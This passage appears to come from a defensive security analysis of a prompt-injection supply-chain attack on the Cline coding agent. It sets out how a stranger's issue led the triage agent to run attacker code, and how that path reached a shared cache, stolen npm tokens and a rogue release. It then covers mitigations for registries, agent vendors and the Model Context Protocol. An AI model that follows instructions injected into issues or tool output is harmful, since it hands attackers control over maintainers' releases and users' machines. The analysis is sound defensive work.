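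### Removing one link from the Cline attack

The attack on Cline probably needed an issue opened by a stranger, an agent that followed the instructions in it, a shared cache and a token that still worked. The table shows what would have happened if Cline or npm had changed only one thing. It assumes that issue 8904 led to the stolen token, which is likely but unproven.

| Change | Where the attack stops | What the attacker could still do |
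|---|---|---|
| Only people with write access can start the agent | The issue starts nothing | Wait for a maintainer to use an agent |
| The model refuses the request | No package reaches the workflow | Reword the title and try again |
| The agent has no shell | The attacker's code never runs | Cause misleading comments or labels |
| npm ignores installation scripts | The package arrives but does nothing | Ask the agent to run another command |
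| Release workflows don't use the shared cache | The code can't reach the publishing tokens | Steal the Claude API key |
| Nightly builds have their own package and publisher | The stolen tokens can't publish production versions | Attack users of the nightly builds |
| npm accepts only short-lived credentials for Cline | There is no stored npm token to steal | Publish from inside the poisoned nightly workflow |
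| Staff test the old token after cancelling it | The release of 17 February fails | Use the token before 9 February |
| npm refuses releases without a build record | Version 2.3.0 never appears | Publish from the poisoned workflow with a valid record |

Three of these changes would have stopped the attack reliably and early: restricting who could start the agent, removing its shell, and keeping the release workflows away from the cache. None of them depends on how the model responds to a malicious issue title. RyotaK had found a way to bypass the restriction on who could start the agent, but Anthropic fixed it on 16 January, twelve days before the attacker opened the issue.

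Removing the shell was probably the best option, because Cline would have kept its automatic triage and lost nothing users would have noticed. A more resistant model might also have stopped the attack, but the attacker opened several issues over three days and could have kept trying.

The later changes give weaker protection. The attacker may have held Cline's tokens for more than a week before Cline tried to cancel them. Short-lived credentials would have forced the attacker to publish during a nightly run, which is harder to time but possible, as the May attack shows. They also would not have affected the tokens for the two editor marketplaces, which were more dangerous.

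### What only registries, vendors and protocol authors can change

Cline's maintainers could have made most of these changes themselves, but only if they had known about each danger in advance. Few maintainers know that an agent with read-only access to the code can tamper with a release through a cache. If strangers can trigger a workflow, GitHub can stop it from writing to any cache that release workflows read, which would protect all maintainers' projects at once.

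GitHub, which also owns npm, has changed several defaults that these attacks relied on. In December 2025, npm cancelled its old permanent tokens and limited new publishing tokens to 90 days. Those changes would not have stopped the Cline attack, in which only about three weeks passed between the issue and the unauthorised release. In July 2026, npm stopped running installation scripts by default, which blocks the method that both Cline's attacker and the Nx malware used. According to Adebayo, GitHub fixed the flaw that tied trusted publishing to a project's name on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report.

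GitHub's own workflow agents now start with read-only access and no longer need a personal access token, but an organisation can still give an agent access to private repositories and let it answer the public. GitHub knows which repositories are private and where each comment will appear, so it could block that combination or at least warn about it.

npm could go further with provenance. It could hold back a release that has no signed build record when earlier versions of the same package had one, as with Cline 2.3.0. Such a check would protect users even if maintainers forget to turn off publishing with stored tokens, as Cline's apparently did, and it would work even though coding assistants almost never look.

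Agent vendors control the program around the model, so only they can make that program check fingerprints and signatures before every installation. Anthropic and OpenAI added a fingerprint check for plugins after AIR's report. They could also check tool descriptions by recording the text a user approved and asking for approval again when a server changes it.

The Model Context Protocol provides less control, because a specification can require a program to ask for consent but can't make it do so. A June 2025 revision changed how agents log in to servers, making it harder for a hostile server to use a login meant for another one. It also let tools return data in a fixed structure. This can reduce injection when a tool returns only numbers or dates, but a structured reply can also include text written by a stranger, such as an issue title, which may contain injected instructions.

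The protocol could define a standard label for the parts of a reply that outsiders can write. GitHub's server can identify who wrote each comment, and Sentry's can identify which fields came from a visitor's browser, but an agent has to guess. A label alone would not make a model safe, since Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can influence a model more than the tag around it. The label would be more useful in a system like CaMeL, where ordinary code can read it and block the action.
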